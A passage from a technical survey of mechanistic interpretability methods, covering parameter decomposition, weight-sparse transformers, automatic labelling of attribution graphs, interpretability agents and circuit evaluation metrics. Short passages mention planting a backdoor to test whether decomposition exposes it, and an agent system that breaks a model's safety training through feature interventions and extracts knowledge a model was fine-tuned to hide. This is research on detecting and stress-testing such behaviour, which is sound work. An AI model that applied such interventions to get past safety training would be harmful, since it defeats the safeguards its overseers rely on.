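A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations extend along v and outputs u scaled by that amount. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as the toy case requires. Subcomponents that work together, perhaps in different layers, can be grouped into larger components afterwards.

To replace k and the gradients, the team trained a function that predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (the network needs it in full). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

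m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full. One loss penalises changes in the output, and another penalises high values of g, since otherwise the function could simply rate everything as important.

Using random strengths catches errors that removing subcomponents entirely would miss. Suppose subcomponent A raises a logit by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unnecessary. But with A at 0.9 of its strength and B at 0.2, the logit shifts by 2.1, which shows that they do affect the output. The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones where APD had failed.

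### A decomposed language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used the next version of the method to decompose a whole language model, a four-layer network with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. Researchers had previously applied the stochastic method only to toy networks and a single layer of GPT-2 small.

They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), because it doesn't rely on random strengths alone. It also searches for the strengths of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that damage the output most. The full loss is

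L = β₁L(adversarial) + β₂L(random) + β₃L(importance) + β₄L(frequency) + β₅L(remainder)

where the β values set the balance between the terms. The frequency term penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated jobs. The remainder is whatever part of the original weights the subcomponents fail to add up to.

The team split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on different selections of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it predicted text equally well.

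| Subcomponents in the run | Loss (lower is better) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None: original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important subcomponents, the model performs about as well as it did a tenth of the way through training, so an explanation based on them leaves out much of what it learned later. When an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, that model performed as well as it had 10 per cent of the way through training, though such different models are hard to compare.

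The number of subcomponents in use seems to depend on the network rather than the settings. When the team varied the number available from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features, however many they had, by splitting broad features into narrower ones. VPD also reproduced the model better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the team trained and tested the methods on the same objectives.

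VPD also covers attention, which the attribution graphs described earlier hold fixed. In this model, several heads attend to the previous token, although researchers often credit this behaviour to one head. One pair of subcomponents seems to be responsible for it across all of these heads. Ablating one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

### Do explanations of single prompts add up?

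Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. Six were enough when they removed all the others, and the probability rose to 0.895. The six have a simple interpretation, in which one pathway carries forward from "princess" the information that the subject is female, and another detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

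This explanation is incomplete, because the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when the team chose the worst strengths for the subcomponents outside the set of six. The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. When the team searched for a set that could withstand such choices, they got one with 150 subcomponents, and the worst strengths they found still lowered the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same problem, since researchers usually find them by removing everything else in one fixed way.

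For "The prince lost", the corresponding set had 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess set, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those that detect the verb, but the pathway for femaleness was missing. When the princess prompt was run on a set of six subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the male pronoun is the default.

An explanation of the whole network would have to combine sets like these. If the set S₁ explains the output on input x₁, and S₂ explains the output on x₂, then keeping both sets should still give the right outputs:

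f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁)
f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

This works only if the extra components in S₂ do not disrupt the output on x₁. A decomposition could fail this condition by having a separate component for each training text, which produces the right output for that text and is marked as unimportant on all others. Each text would then need only one component to match the network's output perfectly, but the components would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. Varying the strengths of the unimportant components rules this out, because the components for other texts would interfere.

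The decomposition only partly passes this test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, by which point the predictions were completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right target, because a thorough search can add up small amounts of noise from parts that play no real role. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

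They also tested whether a subcomponent keeps its role across many texts by editing one that is important at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes to promote the letter "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces. For comparison, they fine-tuned small adapters to do the same. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did but disturbed unrelated text more, and one trained on 947 examples did better on both. The team chose emoticons because the model had parts devoted to them. The result therefore shows that such an edit is possible, but not that most behaviours are this easy to isolate.

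*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies parameter decomposition to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues tie each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes, because otherwise many different decompositions would fit the same weights. They train each component to reconstruct what happens at its own weight matrix, which makes the method easier to scale. They report recovering mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit, but their components depend on the quality of the activation features, a dependence that Braun and colleagues had set out to avoid.

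### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided decomposition by training a network with few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until about one weight in 1,000 was left in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

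The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow its name.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it to a fixed standard. Each node had a learned on/off switch that either kept its activation or replaced it with the node's average over the training text. The nodes were small units, such as single neurons and single channels of an attention head, and the edges were individual nonzero weights. Each switch had the same setting for every prompt and token, so each circuit covers a whole task, which is more than an attribution graph covers but much less than all inputs.

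The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. When the team ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer is active on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think they could have understood it without the task to guide them. They were less hopeful about a circuit for counting brackets, whose main components have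 283 such edges.

The bracket circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding tokens, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 has an average of 0.1, so the circuit tells them apart. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average also falls to 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one. Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and found them in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

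These examples are probably easier to understand than most, since the team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Only some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning across the rest of the training text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one by one, far more than in dense models.

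### Loss of capability, and a bridge to dense models

Removing more weights from a model of a given size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The team therefore doesn't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

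They instead tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, small networks that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translation and close matches between the dense model's output and that of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

In a test with two four-layer models, the team changed a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They switched its value from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker when they made a similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. So the dense model holds information that corresponds to these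 two channels, but the results don't show that it computes this information in the same way as the sparse model.

### What a deployed model would require

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models that people care about. A model with 67 billion parameters would be a thousand times larger than the one they decomposed. At that size, they would have to show that the important subcomponents reproduce much more of the model's ability, and that combined explanations hold under the ablations people would want to perform. They would also have to explain how subcomponents interact. Their current graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt, but don't give a rule for predicting that influence on a new prompt.

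Rare inputs are a problem here, as they are for descriptions of neurons. If a trigger never appears in the text used for the decomposition, the loss does not reward separating out the weights that respond to it. Those weights must still be in the sum, but they could be in the remainder or mixed into a subcomponent whose description seems harmless. One could test this by planting a backdoor in a model, decomposing the model on text without the trigger, and checking whether any subcomponent reveals the backdoor.

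For weight-sparse training, the main question is whether the sparse model's circuits are also the dense model's circuits. Two successful edits in a small model are early evidence that they are, but the two models would have to match on a wide range of inputs, including those on which the dense model misbehaves. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. That might make the method practical for a large model, but the explanation would then cover only situations that someone had thought to include.

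## How is a circuit described in words automatically?

The algorithm that traced the Dallas circuit in Llama returned 257 neurons and the strengths of the connections between them. People still had to read the neurons' descriptions, group the ones that seemed to belong together, and name the groups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours. At that rate, annotating the graphs for a thousand prompts would take one person about a year.

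Many graphs are also much bigger than the Dallas one. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports graphs with 600 to 5,000 features for short factual prompts to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Researchers have therefore started using programs and language models for the grouping and naming. These systems differ mainly in the evidence they use to group nodes.

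### Profiles instead of top examples

Someone who labels a neuron by hand usually looks at the text where it is most active and at the tokens its output vector would favour if later layers changed nothing. Both kinds of evidence concern the token where the neuron is active, but the neuron may depend on a much earlier word or affect a prediction several tokens later. Transluce's *ADAG* calls this problem locality bias.

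The team drew 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, collected the 20 web excerpts on which each was most active, and measured how much of each activation came from nearby tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, and nearby text explained less and less in later layers. A similar problem appeared on the output side, where more than half the time the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made that prediction.

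ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt, with two parts:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ
output contribution to token j = a · ∂yⱼ/∂a

Here, a is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for the i-th token of the prompt, and yⱼ is the logit of a possible next token j. In an example with invented numbers, a neuron has an activation of 2 on the last word of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its profile might attribute 1.5 of this to "Dallas" and 0.4 to "state", and show that the neuron adds 0.6 to the logit of "Austin" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit of "Oklahoma". A list of top-activating excerpts would only show that the neuron is active on "is".

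ADAG holds attention patterns fixed when it computes profiles, so the profiles leave out any effect a word has by redirecting attention. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the second "John" matters largely because it makes later heads attend less to that name, and a profile would miss that effect.

### Grouping by inputs and outputs together

ADAG next compares every pair of neurons. It computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions and of their output contributions, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

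similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

where p is the input similarity and q the output similarity. The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are. The table compares it with an ordinary average for three invented pairs of neurons that "Dallas" activates.

| Effect of the two neurons on the output | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both promote "Austin" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
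| They promote mostly different words | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One promotes "Austin", the other suppresses it | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last pair should be in separate groups, because the two neurons' effects would partly cancel if they were steered together. ADAG averages each pair's similarity over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that puts similar items in the same group. The user chooses the number of groups.

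The team compared this method with several others on prompts about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposed effects on the output. When the team applied standard clustering algorithms directly to the profiles, between 10 and 23 per cent of pairs had completely opposed effects. The harmonic mean explains only a small part of that difference, since the figure was still just 0.5 per cent with an ordinary mean and negative values removed. However, the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap, was 0.19.

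To describe a group, ADAG averages the profiles of its neurons and runs the explainer–simulator procedure twice. For the inputs, it uses the small models that Transluce trained to describe single neurons. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives each prompt with a list of possible next tokens and the group's effect on each token, and writes a description. The same model then acts as the simulator and predicts these effects. For both inputs and outputs, ADAG keeps the highest-scoring of several descriptions. A larger model condenses the two descriptions into a short label.

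### The capitals test

People had already sorted neurons from the Dallas circuit into groups, so the team could test the descriptions separately from the clustering. An expert and the machine each described eight of these groups from the same information. On inputs, the machine's descriptions scored 0.774 on average and the expert's 0.779. On outputs, the machine's scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648.

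The machine's and the expert's scores differed widely for some groups, which the averages don't show. For the group "say Austin", the machine's description of the inputs scored 0.437, compared with 0.665 for the expert's. For "state", its description of the outputs scored 0.810, compared with 0.477. The machine also had an advantage because its description for each group was the best of 20 attempts, as scored by the same simulator that produced the final score. On outputs, one model both wrote and simulated the descriptions, so it may have done better with its own wording than with a person's. The apparent tie on inputs is therefore more reliable than the machine's apparent win on outputs.

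The team then ran the whole pipeline on the capitals prompts, without any groups made by people, and ablated each of the 64 clusters in turn. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Most ablations barely changed this, but three had effects that fit the labels:

- Without the cluster labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent.
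- Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 per cent, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent.
- Without "not[southern capitals]", whose neurons suppress such answers, "Austin" rose to 98.4 per cent.

The first result matches what researchers had found earlier by changing a single hand-picked neuron. This is good evidence that the pipeline can recover a known circuit, although people chose the number of clusters and already knew what a sensible answer would be. The team also applied ADAG to a prompt that makes Llama give harmful medical advice, where nobody had drawn the circuit by hand.

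### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues took a simpler approach, using a language model to sort transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini first described each feature from five excerpts and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then read the prompt and the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, and proposed named supernodes. It assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, then merged supernodes with the same meaning and dropped irrelevant ones. Processing a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features cost about 5 cents.

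Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a judge model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for human groups and 81 per cent for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic groups, because the pipeline formed them by comparing descriptions like these. A person may group two features because of where they sit in the graph, even if their descriptions look different. In the other test, the judge had to find the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features, and it scored 82 per cent for both human and automatic groups.

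The pipeline did well on questions that need an intermediate fact. For 100 prompts about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, it produced a supernode for that step 97 times. In two of the other three cases, the pruned graph contained a suitable feature that the pipeline had failed to group, and in the third it contained none. Steering confirmed that these supernodes affect the answer, since suppressing them made the right answer less probable and doubling them made it more probable.

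Automatic labelling lets researchers look for circuits without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues annotated the graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was. They then read the top 10 and considered two worth presenting. In one of these, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained many features for rivers and streams, although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the team let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had represented the river before naming it. This remains a hypothesis. Because so few of the top-rated graphs were worth presenting, the search still depends heavily on people reading the results.

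### Grouping by behaviour

A description based on a general collection of text may miss what a feature does in a particular prompt, so Birardi and Paulo use new prompts, or probes, for each graph. For the Dallas prompt, a language model proposes concepts such as "Texas" and "capital", then writes four or five probes that resemble the original sentence, for example "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records where each feature is most active in each probe, and fixed rules convert the pattern into a role and a name.

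The rules named one feature "Say (capital)" because it was active on "is", "the" and "as" in the probes, and "capital" came next each time. In the Dallas prompt it was most active on "is", so that prompt alone could have suggested a detector for the word "is". A feature that is most active on the same meaningful word in at least 80 per cent of the probes is named after that word. The rules have separate categories for features that respond to a family of related words, and for features with diffuse activity that seem to encode a relation. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and a researcher can look up which threshold put each one there.

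The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the rules placed 458 of them in eight supernodes. A public graph annotated by hand used 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic groups carried 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30 per cent for the human ones, but this is partly because they included more than 20 times as many features.

For a more demanding comparison, Birardi and Paulo tried to replace one state with another inside the model. They took a prompt about each of the other 49 states, suppressed the features for that state, and amplified the features for Texas. The model answered "Austin" in 40 of 49 cases with the automatic groups for Texas, and in 38 with the human groups, which had far fewer features. Random features from the same layers never worked. In a wider test with all pairs of states, the automatic groups succeeded 72.8 per cent of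 the time.

The rules, which Birardi and Paulo developed on prompts about capitals, worked less consistently on other topics. Swaps succeeded for 77.8 per cent of pairs on prompts about who wrote the book in which a character appears, 41.7 per cent on prompts about who founded a company, and 18.9 per cent on prompts about a painter's first name. With random features, the success rate was at most 7.6 per cent in each of these domains. Each figure counts a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked after a search for a suitable steering strength, and the random features had a similar search.

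In three of the four domains, steering the random control features suppressed the original answer more than steering the labelled ones did, but it rarely led the model to the intended new answer. So if another experiment steers a group called "Texas" and the model stops saying "Austin", this is weak evidence for the label, because a large enough disturbance could do the same. A specific new answer is stronger evidence because it is much harder to produce by accident.

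### Descriptions from the weights

Both of these methods need example texts. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to get descriptions from the weights alone. An edge in an attribution graph is the earlier feature's activation times a weight. With transcoders, and leaving aside the corrections for attention and normalisation, the weight from feature s to a later feature t is

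w(s→t) = dₛ · eₜ

where dₛ is the vector that s writes and eₜ is the vector that t reads. This product is the same for every prompt. It can therefore show which earlier features are able to activate t, and a similar product with the vectors for the vocabulary shows which words can.

Most of these products are noise, so the WeightLens method keeps only those far larger than the rest. It works through the layers in order and also adds the words that describe strongly connected earlier features. It then runs the model on each candidate word and drops those that don't activate the feature. The remaining words are the description, and no explainer model has to interpret them.

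The method produced a validated description for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Where it succeeded, its descriptions were about as good as or better than those from top-activating text at telling someone how to write a sentence that activates the feature, but worse at covering everything else that activates it. Features that depend on context, which are common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, mostly have no such description.

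For those features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues return to example texts but use the circuit to interpret them. Their second method, CircuitLens, finds the earlier tokens that activated the feature through attention and masks the rest of the text before passing it to an explainer model. It also groups the examples by the attention heads and earlier features involved, because a feature can become active for several reasons. One feature in a middle layer of Gemma was active on words with nothing obvious in common. Masking the irrelevant text showed that the examples were references to something already mentioned, signalled by words such as "this", "former" and "latter". Another feature was active on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly made the model write "the basis of" or "based on".

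All the methods in the study, including the older ones, did poorly when the researchers steered a feature and checked whether the output changed as the feature's description implied. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is because many features have overlapping functions, so changing one has little effect on the output. They suggest testing groups of features instead, which is another reason to label supernodes as well as single nodes.

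### Agents that run their own experiments

In these pipelines, researchers decide in advance what evidence the language model will see. A model can instead act as an agent and explore the graph or the network itself. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, gives several cooperating agents a question, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents follow edges through an attribution graph and can steer features. Tan and colleagues tested the system on finding spurious features, extracting knowledge that a model had been fine-tuned to hide, and breaking a model's safety training by intervening on its features. Without any extra training, the system matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph. Success at such tasks shows that the answers are useful, which a score for individual labels can't show. But a capable agent could also gain from trying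 out interventions, so these results don't establish that the agents understood the circuit.

An agent's account of a circuit is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. Published circuits offer a reference, but the agent may have read about them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised at least one of the six published analyses they used. They also found that an agent that designed its own experiments did no better on these circuits than a system that made a single pass over a fixed set of results.

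*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using networks whose circuits are known by design. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained so that particular attention heads and MLPs carry out particular steps of a short program. Khan and colleagues annotated each of these 163 components with a sentence about what it does and one of five role tags: indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner.

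One network computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "c, x, a", the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer acts as an indicator by marking each "x", and an attention head in the second layer acts as an aggregator by averaging the marks. The agent receives a few inputs and outputs and a list of the circuit's components, but not a description of the network's task.

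Their agent, HyVE, works on one component at a time:

1. It plans an observation, writes code to inspect the component's activations or attention, and summarises the result.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It plans an intervention that could refute the hypothesis, writes the code and runs it.
4. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, it proposes another, up to three in all.

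For the MLP that marks each "x", a good test swaps its activations between an "x" and another letter. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change as though the letters themselves had been swapped. After HyVE has finished with every component, it assigns the role tags and infers the task. The table shows how it performed with four language models.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
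|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role tags are easier than they look, because an agent that always answered "mapper" would get 44 per cent of them right (72 of 163 components). The descriptions are a better test. Two judge models marked each description as wrong, partly right or right, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower mark. The best average was 0.59, which is not far above what an agent would get if all its descriptions were partly right.

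The three commercial models were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample of 17 components that people checked, nearly all the models' first hypotheses followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed, often because it confused the dimensions of an array, miscounted positions after the special token at the start of the text, or misused the software library. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were more likely to leave part of the hypothesis unchecked.

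In one failed case, the network multiplied each number in a list by the list's length, turning 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18, and an MLP computed the length. The agent hypothesised that this MLP "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", which is true of almost any MLP. It tested this by ablating the three most active neurons, but the claim was too vague for any result to count against it.

Testing improves the final account. Without the validation stage, the share of tasks identified fell from 83 to 69 per cent for Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent for Claude, but only from 63 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.4. Without the observation stage, Claude's share fell to 57 per cent.

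Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Some of its ten components seem to contain the answer when their activations are decoded into words, but intervening on them has little effect. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's 10 descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's, and 1 of Gemini's. Gemini often described a component as helping to produce the answer because it carried information about the answer. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark by a narrow margin, so success on small networks that follow a program may be a poor guide to performance on a language model. However, ten components are too few to rank the three agents.

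### From labelled parts to the whole

The HyVE results only partly support the idea that an agent that labels more components correctly also understands more circuits. Claude got the most role tags right, but Gemini identified more tasks. An agent can also identify a circuit's task without examining its components. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the benchmark's tasks with the same model and no prescribed steps. It identified as many tasks as HyVE, but it performed an intervention in only 15 cases, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct summary of what a circuit does is therefore poor evidence that someone has found out how it works.

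Labels can also be accurate but too vague to combine. When Patel and colleagues applied their pipeline to arithmetic, the supernodes' names were too coarse to capture the known structure. A group called "numbers" might track a sum's last digit or its approximate size, which would play different parts in the calculation. A person would use each feature's layer and position and the edges between features to tell such cases apart, but the pipeline ignores this information. ADAG does draw edges between its labelled clusters, but these show how strongly one cluster influences another, not the rule that connects them.

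A short label may not describe even its own component accurately on every input. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia 160M, a small model, a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues examined it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. An explanation of a larger circuit that relied on this label would often be wrong about what the head passes on.

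Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to describe a circuit in words. He selected six heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small whose patching effects added up to 61.4 per cent of the logit gap, and gave the language model their names, their attention weights and the prediction. Its sentences scored 99 per cent for quality, compared with 60 per cent for sentences from a fixed template. But the score came from a checklist of whether the text mentions specific heads, attention percentages, the prediction and both names. The template sentences lost two of the five points because they contained no actual percentages and left out the second name. Nobody asked human readers whether either version helped them.

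The six heads were also a weak basis for an explanation. Mahale reports that they were fully sufficient for the prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the 61.4 per cent. Ablating them removed only 22 per cent of the logit gap, while ablating six random heads removed 28.8 per cent. Backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had already found in this circuit, probably explain part of the small effect of ablating the six.

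For the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, the generated explanation said that one head puts 66.5 per cent of its attention on "Mary" and 7 per cent on "John". This describes the last step of the circuit but not why the head prefers "Mary". In Wang and colleagues' account, the head prefers "Mary" because earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer attention away from it. A reader who knows this can predict that the model will answer "John" if Mary gives the drink instead, which can't be predicted from the two percentages.

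## How can one tell whether a circuit explanation is correct?

Mahale's explanation of the indirect-object circuit read well, but removing the six heads it relied on did less damage than removing six random ones. An explanation can identify the wrong parts of a network, or identify the right parts but be wrong about what they do. Most common tests check only whether an explanation identifies the right parts.

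### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their 26-head circuit by three criteria:

- A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, even with everything outside it ablated.
- It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including parts that matter only when others fail.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous.

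Researchers usually report faithfulness as a fraction. If s is a measure of performance, such as the average logit gap between the right answer and a wrong one, then

faithfulness = [s(C) − s(∅)] / [s(M) − s(∅)]

where M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the whole model had a gap of 3 in favour of "are" on "The parents", and a gap of −2 when all its activations came from "The parent". A circuit with a gap of 2 therefore has a faithfulness of (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out parts working against the right answer may outperform the whole model.

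To test completeness, researchers remove the same set of parts, K, from the circuit and from the whole model. Performance should fall to about the same level in both. Suppose a circuit contained GPT-2's three name mover heads but not their backups. Without the name movers, this circuit would lose most of its logit gap, while the whole model loses only 5 per cent, so the circuit must be incomplete. A full test would cover every possible K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can try only a selection. Testing minimality also involves removing a set K, because removing a head that has a backup may have little effect unless the backup is removed too.

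Wang and colleagues concluded that the criteria supported their circuit but also pointed to gaps in it. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that the formal definitions can give counterintuitive results. Faithfulness metrics usually compare averages, so a circuit with a gap of 6 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest can match a model with a gap of 3 on all of them. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), agreement on a single prompt is also very limited evidence that the circuit and the model use the same algorithm, and adding useful edges can even make their outputs differ more on that prompt.

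### How the ablation changes the answer

The faithfulness of 0.8 in the example depends on where the replacement activations come from. Suppose the circuit leaves out a component that detects that a verb should come next. Replacement activations from "The parent" still carry that information, because a verb comes next there too, but average activations don't. With average activations, the gap might be 1.2 for the circuit and 0 for the fully ablated model, so the same circuit would have a faithfulness of 1.2 / 3 = 0.4.

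The choice of replacement activations also affects which circuit an algorithm finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, with the same threshold but a different order of attention heads each time. The circuits averaged 353 edges when activations were replaced with those from a second prompt, and 2,195 when they were replaced with zeros. The circuits found with zeros were also slightly less accurate.

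Researchers must also choose which connections to leave in place during the test. If an algorithm selects two of an attention head's fifty outgoing connections, a strict test keeps only those two, but many studies keep all fifty. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

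Even a strict faithfulness score doesn't measure how much the intact model depends on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a measure called kill, computed by ablating only the circuit. Kill equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating everything. If removing the circuit from the example lowered the model's gap from 3 to 2, kill would be (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2. When a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a kill of 0.2, the circuit and the rest of the network can each do most of the task alone.

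### Causal scrubbing

A circuit's faithfulness score does not depend on how its heads are labelled, so every label could be wrong without changing the score. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a test that also covers the labels. The test, causal scrubbing, starts from a hypothesis about what information each part of a model carries and how the model combines it. Such a hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable between inputs, so researchers swap them and check whether the model still behaves the same way.

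Take the hypothesis that the four heads in layers 7 and 8 of the indirect-object circuit pass on the position of the repeated name and nothing else. A test could go like this:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".
2. Replace the four heads' activations with those from a sentence about Alice and Bob in which the repeated name, "Bob", has the same position as "John".
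3. Replace the activations of components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with those from randomly chosen sentences.
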